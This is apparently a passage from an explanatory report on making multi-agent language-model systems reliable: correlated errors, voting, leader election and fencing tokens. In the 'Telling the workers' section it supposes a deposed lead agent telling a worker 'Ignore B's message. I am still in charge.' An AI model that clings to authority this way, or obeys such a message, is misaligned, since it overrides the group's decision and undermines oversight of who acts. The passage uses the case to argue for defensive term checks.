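Wang and colleagues checked whether agents that agreed on an answer were still unsure of it. They asked each agent for a probability for every possible answer, averaged the agents' probabilities, and kept all answers above a threshold set using questions with known answers. If more than one answer remained, the question went to a person. This flagged 81.9 per cent of the unanimous errors, but also 31.9 per cent of the cases in which the agents were unanimously right. A simpler rule, which asked a person whenever the leading answer's average probability was below 0.95, did almost as well, flagging 79.4 per cent of the unanimous errors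 and 26.8 per cent of the unanimous correct answers. Caution can leave the agents little to decide. When a version of the method stopped as soon as only one answer remained, it settled only 6.2 per cent of law questions without a person.

### When two answers count as the same

Agents can easily count votes for red or blue, but free-text answers are harder to count. If the lead writes "order from firm A at £310,000" and a deputy writes "A's offer of £310k is the best", a program that compares the exact words will find no agreement. The group needs a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing before it can tell whether it has a quorum.

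Testing whether answers agree can be simple if they have a fixed form. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts multiple-choice answers as the same if they select the same option, and mathematical answers if they are equal, whatever the reasoning behind them. For other text, designers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and count two answers as the same if their numbers are close enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* does this so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer. Another language model can also judge whether answers match. *D-Mem* (2026) instructs a model to decide whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing, giving "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as an example of a match.

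*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a test of whether answers mean the same thing can separate equivalent answers or merge different ones. Separating equivalent answers can keep the group from acting, because it finds no quorum even though its members agree. Merging different answers is more dangerous because the group may act on an agreement that doesn't exist. This would happen if the test treated "buy from firm A" and "buy from firm A only if it extends the warranty" as the same answer.

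*Robusto-2* (2026) points out that embeddings cannot distinguish two opposite answers to one question from answers to two different questions, since both pairs come out as dissimilar. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reports that a group's performance can also depend on which embedding model is used and on the distance at which two answers count as different.

Language-model judges are fairly reliable on short factual answers, where *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* cites an accuracy of about 94 per cent. They do less well on harder material. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge scored how closely five answers to a question about images agreed in meaning. Its score matched that of human experts in 66 per cent of cases and was within one point in 91 per cent.

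Two answers may also match a third without matching each other. Suppose three approvers propose price limits of £300,000, £305,000 and £310,000, and the test accepts differences of up to £5,000. The middle proposal matches both of the others, which are £10,000 apart. The way the program clusters the answers then determines whether the group has two votes or three, and for which limit.

An agent that judges whether approvers agreed to the same thing can decide a close vote, so it can become a new single point of failure. The purchasing company could avoid this by having each approver fill in a form with the supplier, model, quantity, price and delivery date. Each approver could then use ordinary software to check that the entries match exactly. The form would have to include every detail that matters, because three approvers could agree on all five entries and still order laptops without graphics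 cards.

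## When do backup agents fail together?

Backup agents fail together when something they share goes wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The purchasing company's lead and two deputies, for example, might all run on the same provider's servers, read the same quotes, or have learned the same false belief in training.

### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers introduced a simple way to include common causes in their calculations. Let p be the probability that one agent fails, and let β be the share of its failures whose cause strikes every copy. The remaining failures are independent. The probability that two agents both fail is then approximately

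βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose that each agent gets 5 per cent of orders wrong. If all the failures are independent, two agents are both wrong on 0.25 per cent of orders. If β is 0.2, the figure is

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 1.16 per cent.

Common causes account for 1 percentage point of this, and no number of extra agents can remove it.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two agents both wrong | Three agents all wrong |
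|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

With β at 0.2, adding a third agent lowers the probability only from 1.16 to 1.01 per cent. Keeping two agents but cutting β to 0.05 would lower it from 1.16 to 0.48 per cent. The company would therefore gain more by making its two agents less alike than by adding a third of the same kind.

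This model is crude because it assumes that a common cause strikes either every copy or none. The value of β also depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the company runs a second copy of the lead's AI model on another server. For a crashed process, β is close to 0 because a crash on one server doesn't affect the other. For a misconception, β is close to 1, because if the lead wrongly treats every laptop in a certain series as having a graphics card, the copy will too. For an occasional slip, such as reading 400 as 4,000 once in a thousand attempts, β is somewhere in between. Each copy samples its output at random, so the second may well read the number correctly.

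### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The worry that backups will fail together is older than language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to do the same job, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. This works best if the versions fail independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and describes renewed interest in it now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

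In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program, which they had tested much more heavily.

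The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

More than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle between them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot one of the two cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. These shared faults occurred at both universities, so being taught in the same classroom does not explain them.

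Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process on a small problem. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input, not on whether their faults look alike. Some of the coinciding failures in their experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They also argued that their critics' specification had prescribed so much of the design that the resulting programs were practically identical. A later study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation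 of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

Extra versions still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a majority vote among three of the original 27 programs failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million. A company that assumed independence would have been right to use three programs, but it would have greatly overestimated their reliability.

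### Models that give the same wrong answer

Agents may make the same mistakes even when their language models come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

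Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On the first set of questions, the study's statistical model predicts a match rate of about 60 per cent for two models of average accuracy and about 74 per cent for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points on that set and about 7 on the second.

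These are associations, so they do not explain why accurate models make similar mistakes. Such models may answer the straightforward questions correctly, so that their mistakes are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

Different brand names are also weak evidence that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

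When agents vote, it matters whether those that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. Suppose that two approvers both choose a bad supplier on 5 per cent of orders. If they choose the same one in 60 per cent of these cases, 3 per cent of all orders go to a bad supplier with both votes. On the remaining 2 per cent, the approvers disagree, so the company can see that something may be wrong.

Shared mistakes also make one model's review of another less reliable. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. If a deputy approves nearly all of the lead's orders, the lead may be doing well, or the two may share blind spots.

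An applicant rejected by one model may likewise gain little from being assessed by another. In a hiring simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent.

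### Fifteen models on Colombian law

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

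Part of that gap comes from giving every model an equal vote, since the weakest was right on only 57.7 per cent of questions. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models. However, the models' average accuracy was about 74.6 per cent, and the majority of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Shared errors therefore greatly reduced the vote's accuracy.

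At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group in a sense has nearly all the answers but that voting cannot recover them. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if 15 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Some shared failures came from missing information. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned an official resolution that the researchers had not given the models, and another concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Likewise, replacing a deputy in the purchasing group with a different model would not help if no approver has seen the department's original request.

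The researchers also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. This measure includes correct answers, so two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this does not show that a backup's developer is unimportant, nor does it contradict the evidence that models from one developer share more of their errors.

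### Thirty copies of one model

Using many copies of one model helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to make rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced its typical error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 per cent.

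Combining the copies' estimates cancelled out their random differences but not the bias they shared. For example, every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two answers, measured across all the questions. By one common measure, N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For two answers from the same model, ρ was typically 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.10 independent agents. For answers from different models, it was 0.591, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65.

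Debate made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. By the third round, the spread of answers within a team of five had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the error they shared had barely changed. Increasing the randomness of the models' output widened the spread but changed the team's error by at most about 1 per cent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small and medium-sized models with extended reasoning turned off. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found a similar problem in much stronger models. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting a hint, and the models had to work out which one from the opening rounds of 250 games. Three observers judged each player. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the models had no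 evidence about the others.

| Observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5 cut a single observer's error by about two-thirds but cut joint failures by less than half. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three other copies all misread the same player 41 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Opus 5.5. The better model avoided many of the errors that vary from copy to copy, so most of its remaining errors were shared by all copies.

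At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate about these players. The mixed Claude teams failed together somewhat less often than the copies of Opus 5.5, even though their members were individually less accurate.

### When shared errors do less harm

Shared errors are most harmful when one agent is supposed to make up for another's failure. Suppose two agents each get 20 per cent of orders wrong. If an order fails only when both agents are wrong, 4 per cent of orders fail when their errors are independent, and 20 per cent fail when they always get the same orders wrong. If an order fails when either agent is wrong, independent errors cause 36 per cent of orders to fail, while fully shared errors still cause only 20 per cent to fail.

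Beaumaster and Schrater proved a general version of this result and tested it in Hanabi with errors they inserted. Unless a single mistake could lose the whole game, sharing the same errors removed 0.17 to 0.35 of the benefit that perfect knowledge of the conventions would have brought. When every player misread the same teammate, none of them could save that teammate's important cards.

The purchasing company therefore has the most reason to use different models where one agent checks or replaces another, as with the lead and its deputies. It has less reason to do so for the finder and the payer, because they do different jobs and each order needs both to succeed. If the same badly written requests confuse both agents, fewer orders go wrong than if different requests confuse each one.

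### Choosing agents whose errors differ

A company that can afford only a few agents has to balance their accuracy against the overlap in their errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe this overlap with a hidden difficulty that each question has for all the models. If every model has accuracy α and ρ measures how strongly the hidden difficulty links their errors, even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, will be wrong with probability

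Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, this floor is about 12.8 per cent when ρ is 0.55, the average that the researchers measured on medical questions. When ρ is 0.8, at the upper end of what they found within one developer's models, the floor is 17.3 per cent.

The researchers then compared ways to choose five of 12 models for those medical questions, which they had converted into true-or-false statements. The five most accurate models together were wrong 17.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead chose each new model by how much its answers added to those of the models already chosen, the error rate fell to 16.3 per cent. In one run, this method selected two models from OpenAI and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google.

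A third method scored each model by how much its answers revealed about the correct answer, minus a penalty for repeating the answers of models already chosen. It did worse than the other two, with an error of around 17.3 per cent. It chose the most accurate model first, but its third choice in that run was GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked 11th of the 12 in accuracy. The penalty can favour weak models, whose mistakes often make them disagree with strong ones.

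The gain from careful selection was small. In the same run, the best model alone was wrong 16.9 per cent of the time, so asking five well-chosen models instead of one avoided about six errors per 1,000 questions. On film reviews, where the models' errors overlapped even more strongly, selection made little difference. Measuring the overlap also required questions with known answers.

The agent best suited to replace a lead may not be the best one to review its work. Suppose that a purchasing lead is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 orders. The first deputy is wrong on 80, including 40 of the lead's 50, and the second is wrong on 100, including only 10 of the lead's 50. If the lead crashes, the first deputy should take over because it makes fewer mistakes than the second. But the second deputy is the better reviewer of the lead's orders because it misses only 10 of the lead's mistakes, while the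 first misses 40. The second also objects to 90 good orders, compared with the first's 40, so the company would have to decide whether catching more mistakes is worth the delays.

To make this choice, the company has to record which orders each agent gets wrong, not just how many. Joint failures can be too rare to measure. If two agents fail together on 1 per cent of orders, the company needs to check about 1,000 orders to see ten joint failures. If they fail together on one order in 10,000, it needs to check about 100,000. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

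### Different evidence and checks without AI

Different models can still fail together if they depend on the same evidence. Yu and colleagues found that an error in input shared by every agent did several times as much damage as an error in one agent's input. If the finder misreads a quote, the lead and both deputies will see the same wrong price, whichever models they run on. The company could let one deputy open the supplier's original document with a separate tool and compare the order with the department's original request.

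Data on human forecasters also suggest that shared information matters more than shared methods. Beaumaster and Schrater examined 1,894 forecasters in a tournament on world events. People who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training, once the researchers adjusted for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so other differences between the teams could explain part of this gap.

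Rewording the instructions for each agent is a weaker form of variety. Knight and Leveson describe an early software experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person. Any misunderstanding by that person could have appeared in every version. Different instructions have also had little clear effect on language-model agents. When Fortuna and Bertalanič told each agent in a team to break a problem down in a different way, the team's error fell by 4.6 per cent, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods they had tried.

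An ordinary program can sometimes check an order without sharing the models' blind spots. If departments enter the quantity in a form, a short program can compare it with the quantity in the final order and stop an order for 4,000 laptops when the department requested 400. Like the comparison of approvers' forms, this check covers only the details in the form. A person who telephones the supplier or inspects one laptop before the company pays for the other 399 could catch errors that no agent has the information to detect.

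A check can be useful without identifying the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed. The Airbus A310 had a similar system for its flaps and slats. That system disconnected if its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, because the crew could still land safely with backup procedures. The purchasing group could hold an order whenever two agents disagree on it. This would prevent more mistakes if the agents rarely made the same ones, and it would be practical only if the order could wait.

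### Outages and withdrawn models

A company can also lose all its agents at once without any of them making a mistake. Suppose that the lead and both deputies are each down 1 per cent of the time, and that outages at their shared provider cause half of this downtime. All three are then down together for about 44 hours a year. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent failures, gave about half a minute a year. If the company moved one deputy to a second provider with the same outage record, and the two providers failed independently, all three would be down together for about 26 minutes a year.

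Backups that use different developers' models may still depend on the same infrastructure. Manrique and colleagues reached all 15 models in their benchmark through one gateway, OpenRouter. That is sensible for an experiment, but if the purchasing group did the same, an outage at the gateway would cut off every backup. Two providers might also rent computers from the same data centre.

A developer might retire a model, suspend it because of a safety problem, restrict its use of tools or stop serving a particular customer. Such a withdrawal can last much longer than an outage. In the table below, the second and third columns refer to models from the lead agent's developer, and the last refers to an open model from a different developer.

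| What happens | Copy of the lead | Another model from the same developer | Another developer's model | Open model on the company's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead's process crashes | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| The developer's service has an outage | Unavailable | Probably unavailable | Available | Available |
| The developer withdraws the lead's model | Unavailable | Available | Available | Available |
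| The developer stops serving the company | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available | Available |
| The company's own network fails | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | Perhaps available |

A deputy that can cover for the lead for an hour may not be good enough to replace it for a month. If the lead completes 95 per cent of orders and the deputy 85 per cent, the deputy causes one extra failure over ten orders during an outage, but 100 over 1,000 orders after the lead's model is withdrawn. The company may also have written its instructions and tool connections for the lead's model. Occasional turns as lead would show whether the deputy can work with them.

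### Guards who rely on each other

Extra safeguards can make a system less safe if people or agents respond to them by taking less care. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear facilities. He warned that guards may become less careful when they expect others to catch what they miss. Managers who feel better protected may also take greater risks, and each new guard is another person who could help a thief from the inside.

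Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of bad orders. Two equally careful reviewers who make independent mistakes would catch 96 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50 per cent, together they catch 75 per cent, fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone. The second reviewer improves the result only if each still catches more than about 55 per cent.

Knight and Leveson report that some supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would compensate. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. If the versions then failed together more often than expected, the developers would have given up careful testing for protection that the vote could not provide.

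It is unclear whether language-model agents take less care when they know that another agent will check their work. The company's staff could become less careful, for example by no longer reading large orders because three agents have approved them. Giving the deputies permission to approve payments also creates more ways to misuse it. If each agent with this permission has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of falling under an attacker's control, having three such agents instead of one raises the yearly chance that at least one does so from 1 to about 3 per cent.

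The company can avoid part of this problem by requiring two approvals for each payment, so that a compromised agent cannot release money alone. To keep reviewers from relying on each other, it can hide each verdict until all have decided. It can also occasionally add deliberately wrong orders to the queue and count how many each reviewer catches alone.

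## How does authority pass to a successor when the lead agent fails?

A capable deputy can replace a failed lead only if another agent notices the failure, the group settles on a successor, the old lead loses its authority, and the workers and tools start taking instructions from the successor instead. When software does this automatically, engineers call it failover. Removing the old lead's authority is easy to overlook, but it matters because a lead that seems to have crashed may only be slow and may still give instructions.

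Suppose the purchasing company has added two deputies, so that five agents can vote on who leads. They are A, the current lead, and the deputies B, C, D and E. The finder, the checker and the payer do not vote.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that an agent, or the program running it, sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the other agents treat that agent as failed. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many computers, each machine sends its heartbeat by updating the time in a shared record. The central software uses that time to determine whether the machine is available.

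A missed heartbeat does not prove that an agent has crashed. The network may have delayed the message, the agent may have paused, or the observer's clock may be wrong. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong". He mentions programs that paused for several minutes to clear unused memory, and an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

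Agents built on language models can also go silent for minutes while still working. The slowest model in Aegean's tests took more than six minutes per round, so a five-minute timeout would have removed it as lead during an ordinary step.

With a short timeout, the group may replace a lead that is still working, but a long one leaves the group idle after a crash. Suppose that the lead, A, takes 300 steps a day, averages one minute per step and sends a heartbeat only between steps. If step times follow an exponential distribution, the probability that a step outlasts a timeout of T minutes is e^(−T), so an average of 300e^(−T) steps a day would exceed the timeout while A is still working.

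| Timeout | Working leads replaced by mistake | Idle time after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | About 41 a day | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | About 2 a day | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | About 1 every 73 days | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Practically none | 30 minutes |

If A crashes once a month, a ten-minute timeout leaves the group idle for only ten minutes a month. A five-minute timeout would halve that but cause about 60 needless changes of lead. Real agents may have more very long steps than this distribution predicts, so the company should measure how long its lead's steps take before choosing a timeout.

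The company can detect some crashes sooner if the program that runs A sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, even while the language model is still working. The other agents would then notice within a minute if that program crashed. But the program might keep sending heartbeats while it waits for a model that will never respond, or while A repeats the same step, so the group also needs a longer time limit for A to make progress.

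Asking other agents whether the leader is healthy can prevent some false alarms. *Tale of leader election, failure detection and false positives* (2022) describes this check in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. A machine that has lost contact with its leader first asks the other machines about it, and calls off the election if they reply that the leader is healthy. This greatly reduced the number of unnecessary elections. In the purchasing group, the check would help if only the link between A and B had broken, but not if A's model were slow, because every deputy would have stopped hearing from A.

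A planned change of lead does not need a timeout. Before DynamoDB updates the software on a machine, it marks that machine ineligible to lead, which starts an election straight away. The purchasing company could mark A ineligible in the same way when a developer announces that it will withdraw A's model.

None of these methods detects a lead agent that produces wrong output, because it still sends its heartbeats on time. A person or a separate check has to find the mistake and start the succession.

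### A fixed order of succession

The simplest way to choose a successor is to rank the agents in advance. The bully algorithm, which the computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina published in 1982, gives the lead to the highest-ranked agent that is still working. Suppose that the company ranks its agents from A down to E, and that D is the first to notice that A has gone silent:

1. D sends an election message to A, B and C, which all rank above it.
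2. B and C answer, so D drops out and waits for a result.
3. B and C now contact the agents above them. C gets an answer from B and drops out, while B gets no answer from A.
4. B announces to all the others that it is the new lead.

The company knows in advance that B will succeed A, so it can test B as a lead and prepare it for the role. The rule also works when only one agent is left. But if A recovers, it takes the lead back because it outranks B, which is why this is called the bully algorithm. A lead that crashes every hour would therefore take over again after each recovery.

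The bully algorithm assumes that messages arrive reliably and that a timeout correctly identifies a crashed agent. Suppose a network fault separates A and B from C, D and E, but all five are still working. C gets no answer from A or B, so it declares itself lead of its side, while A still leads the other. This is called split brain, where two agents each act on authority they believe only they hold.

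### Election by majority

Raft, an algorithm by Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout, prevents the two halves of a divided group from each electing a lead. It divides time into numbered terms, and each agent may vote only once per term. An agent that has not heard from the lead before its timeout raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. They vote for the first candidate that asks, provided its record of past decisions is at least as complete as their own. A candidate that gets votes from a majority of all the agents, including those that have crashed, becomes lead for that term.

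Two majorities always overlap, so two candidates cannot both win the same term. If a network failure separates A and B from the other three, only those three can elect a new lead. An agent that receives a message with a higher term number than its own accepts the new term and, if it was the lead, steps down.

| | Bully algorithm | Raft |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins | The highest-ranked agent that answers | The first candidate with a majority |
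| Working agents needed, out of five | One | Three |
| Network splits the group into two and three | Each part may choose a lead | Only the part with three can elect a lead |
| The old lead recovers | It takes the lead back | It accepts the new lead |
| The lead gives wrong orders | It stays in charge | It stays in charge |

An election can fail if several agents stand at once. If B and C both stand for term 2, B might get D's vote and C might get E's. Each would then have two votes, counting its own, but need three to win. Raft makes this less likely by giving each agent a random timeout, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so the first agent to stand usually wins before another times out.

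These timeouts are about 2,000 times too short for a group that waits ten minutes for its lead. Suppose the four deputies each wait ten minutes plus a random delay of up to one minute before standing for election. If a request for votes takes one second to reach the others, then in about 6.5 per cent of elections (1 − (59/60)⁴) a second deputy stands before the first deputy's request arrives. If a language model took a minute to read each request, the random delay would have to range up to 15 minutes to bring that figure down to even 24 per cent. An ordinary program should therefore cast the votes on each agent's behalf.

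The company can combine a fixed order with a majority vote by giving B a timeout of ten minutes, C eleven, D twelve and E thirteen. B would then usually stand for election first and win, but it would still need three votes, so a network fault could not produce two leads for the same term. Kubernetes' *Coordinated Leader Election* describes a beta feature that also chooses a leader by a fixed rule. It prefers the component with the oldest version, which keeps versions compatible during upgrades, and breaks ties by creation time.

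### Two leads and one deposit

A correct election does not stop the old lead from acting. Suppose that A, the lead for term 1, decides at 10:00 to approve a deposit of £31,000 for the laptops, but its model stalls before A sends the approval. At 10:10, the deputies elect B for term 2. B finds no deposit in the payment records, so it approves one. At 10:15, A's model responds again. A has not yet received notice of the election, so it sends its own approval.

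| Time | Event | Payment tool that ignores terms | Payment tool that checks terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A decides to pay, then stalls | Nothing to pay | Highest term on record is 1 |
| 10:10 | The deputies elect B for term 2 | No change | No change |
| 10:11 | B registers its term with the tool | No effect | Highest term on record is now 2 |
| 10:12 | B approves the deposit | Pays £31,000 | Pays £31,000 |
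| 10:15 | A approves the deposit | Pays another £31,000 | Refuses, because 1 is lower than 2 |

The first tool pays £62,000, even though the election worked correctly. If B had chosen a different supplier, the company might also have had two contracts for 400 laptops each. Raft guarantees only one lead per term, but it cannot make an outside tool reject requests from an earlier term's lead.

### Leases and fencing tokens

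The company could give A a lease, which is authority that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. If A had held a ten-minute lease and failed to renew it, its authority would have run out before B took over. Leases have the same trade-off as timeouts, because the group may have to wait for a crashed lead's lease to end before a successor can safely act.

A lease is not enough if only its holder checks it. Agent A could confirm that its lease is still valid, stall, and then send the approval after the lease has run out. Kleppmann points out that moving the check closer to the action does not solve this, since a program can pause between the two. Even if A sent the approval in time, the network could deliver it late. He notes that HBase, a database, used to have this kind of bug.

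A fencing token, a number that rises each time authority changes hands, lets a system reject writes from a program that has lost its authority. In Kleppmann's example, one program gets a lease with token 33 and then pauses. Its lease expires, and a second program gets a lease with token 34 and writes to a file. When the first program resumes and tries to write to the same file, the storage system rejects the write because it has already handled a request with a higher token. Hazelcast, which makes data-storage software, uses the same idea in one of its locks.

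In the purchasing group, the term number can serve as the token. B should register its new term with the payment tool before doing anything else. Otherwise, A's approval might arrive while the highest term on record is still 1, and the tool would accept it. Once the tool has recorded term 2, B can check whether A's payment went through, knowing that no payment from term 1 can follow.

Kleppmann's article criticises Redlock, a method for holding a lock on several servers at once. Suppose a program holds a lock on three of five servers, and the clock on one of those three jumps forward. The lock expires early on that server, so a second program can obtain it there and on the two remaining servers. Both programs then act as if they hold the lock. Their majorities overlap, as they should, but the server they share has already dropped the first program's lock. Redlock also doesn't generate an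 increasing number that could serve as a fencing token. Redlock's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a rebuttal. Kleppmann accepted that it made some good points but kept his conclusion.

Some tasks need less protection than this. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. If two agents ask for the same laptop quotes, the company only pays for a few extra model calls, so a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough. Payments and contracts need fencing tokens because a failed lock there could cause damage.

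Ready-made software does not always ensure that only one program acts as leader. The documentation for a version of Kubernetes' leader-election library on pkg.go.dev (2024) warns that the library does not guarantee this. etcd, a data store that many systems use for coordination, comes with a small demonstration in which a program's lease expires and the storage has to reject its outdated request. Even experienced teams get this wrong. In the talk *Leader Election*, Google engineer Medworth (2025) used a serious outage to explain fencing, which blocks such outdated requests. His team had thought the service was doing everything right.

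This works only if the tool checks the token, and a supplier's website will not do so. The company could route all orders, payments and emails to suppliers through a program of its own that rejects requests carrying an outdated term. That program would be a new single point of failure, but if it stopped, it would delay orders instead of duplicating them.

### Telling the workers

Workers also need to be told which agent is the lead. If the finder has not been notified of the election, it may keep sending quotes to A while B waits for them. B should therefore announce its term to every worker, and any lead should include its term number in all its instructions, so that a worker that was offline during the announcement can detect the change from B's next message.

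An ordinary program should check the term before an instruction reaches the worker's language model. Suppose A resumes and writes to the payer, "Ignore B's message. I am still in charge." A language model might follow this instruction, especially if A has led the group for months. A program that compares the message's term with the current one would reject A's message and could send A the current term so that it steps down. The company should also tell its staff that B has taken over, since they may otherwise keep sending requests to A.

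### How backup updaters caused an outage at AWS

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows how a delayed backup can cause serious damage by acting on outdated authority. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* confirms that two redundant updaters interfered with each other. Both were ordinary programs rather than language-model agents, and neither had crashed.

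The updaters maintained DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the numerical address of a service. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for these entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect, so that the loss of one copy would not stop the updates. On the night of 19 October, they failed in the following sequence:

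1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then started to update the entries. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked one of them and quickly applied it to all the entries.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached the main DynamoDB entry for the region and replaced the new plan there with its old one. The check it had made at the start was now out of date.
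5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every address from that entry.

Programs that tried to make a new connection to DynamoDB in the region could no longer find it. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three Enactors could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB recovered after almost three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

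The first Enactor failed in the same way as a lead that checks its lease, stalls and then acts. AWS had prevented two Enactors from mixing their changes to one entry, but an old plan could still replace a newer one. If the DNS service had compared the plans' numbers at each update, as a tool with fencing tokens does, it could have rejected the old plan. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add further protection.

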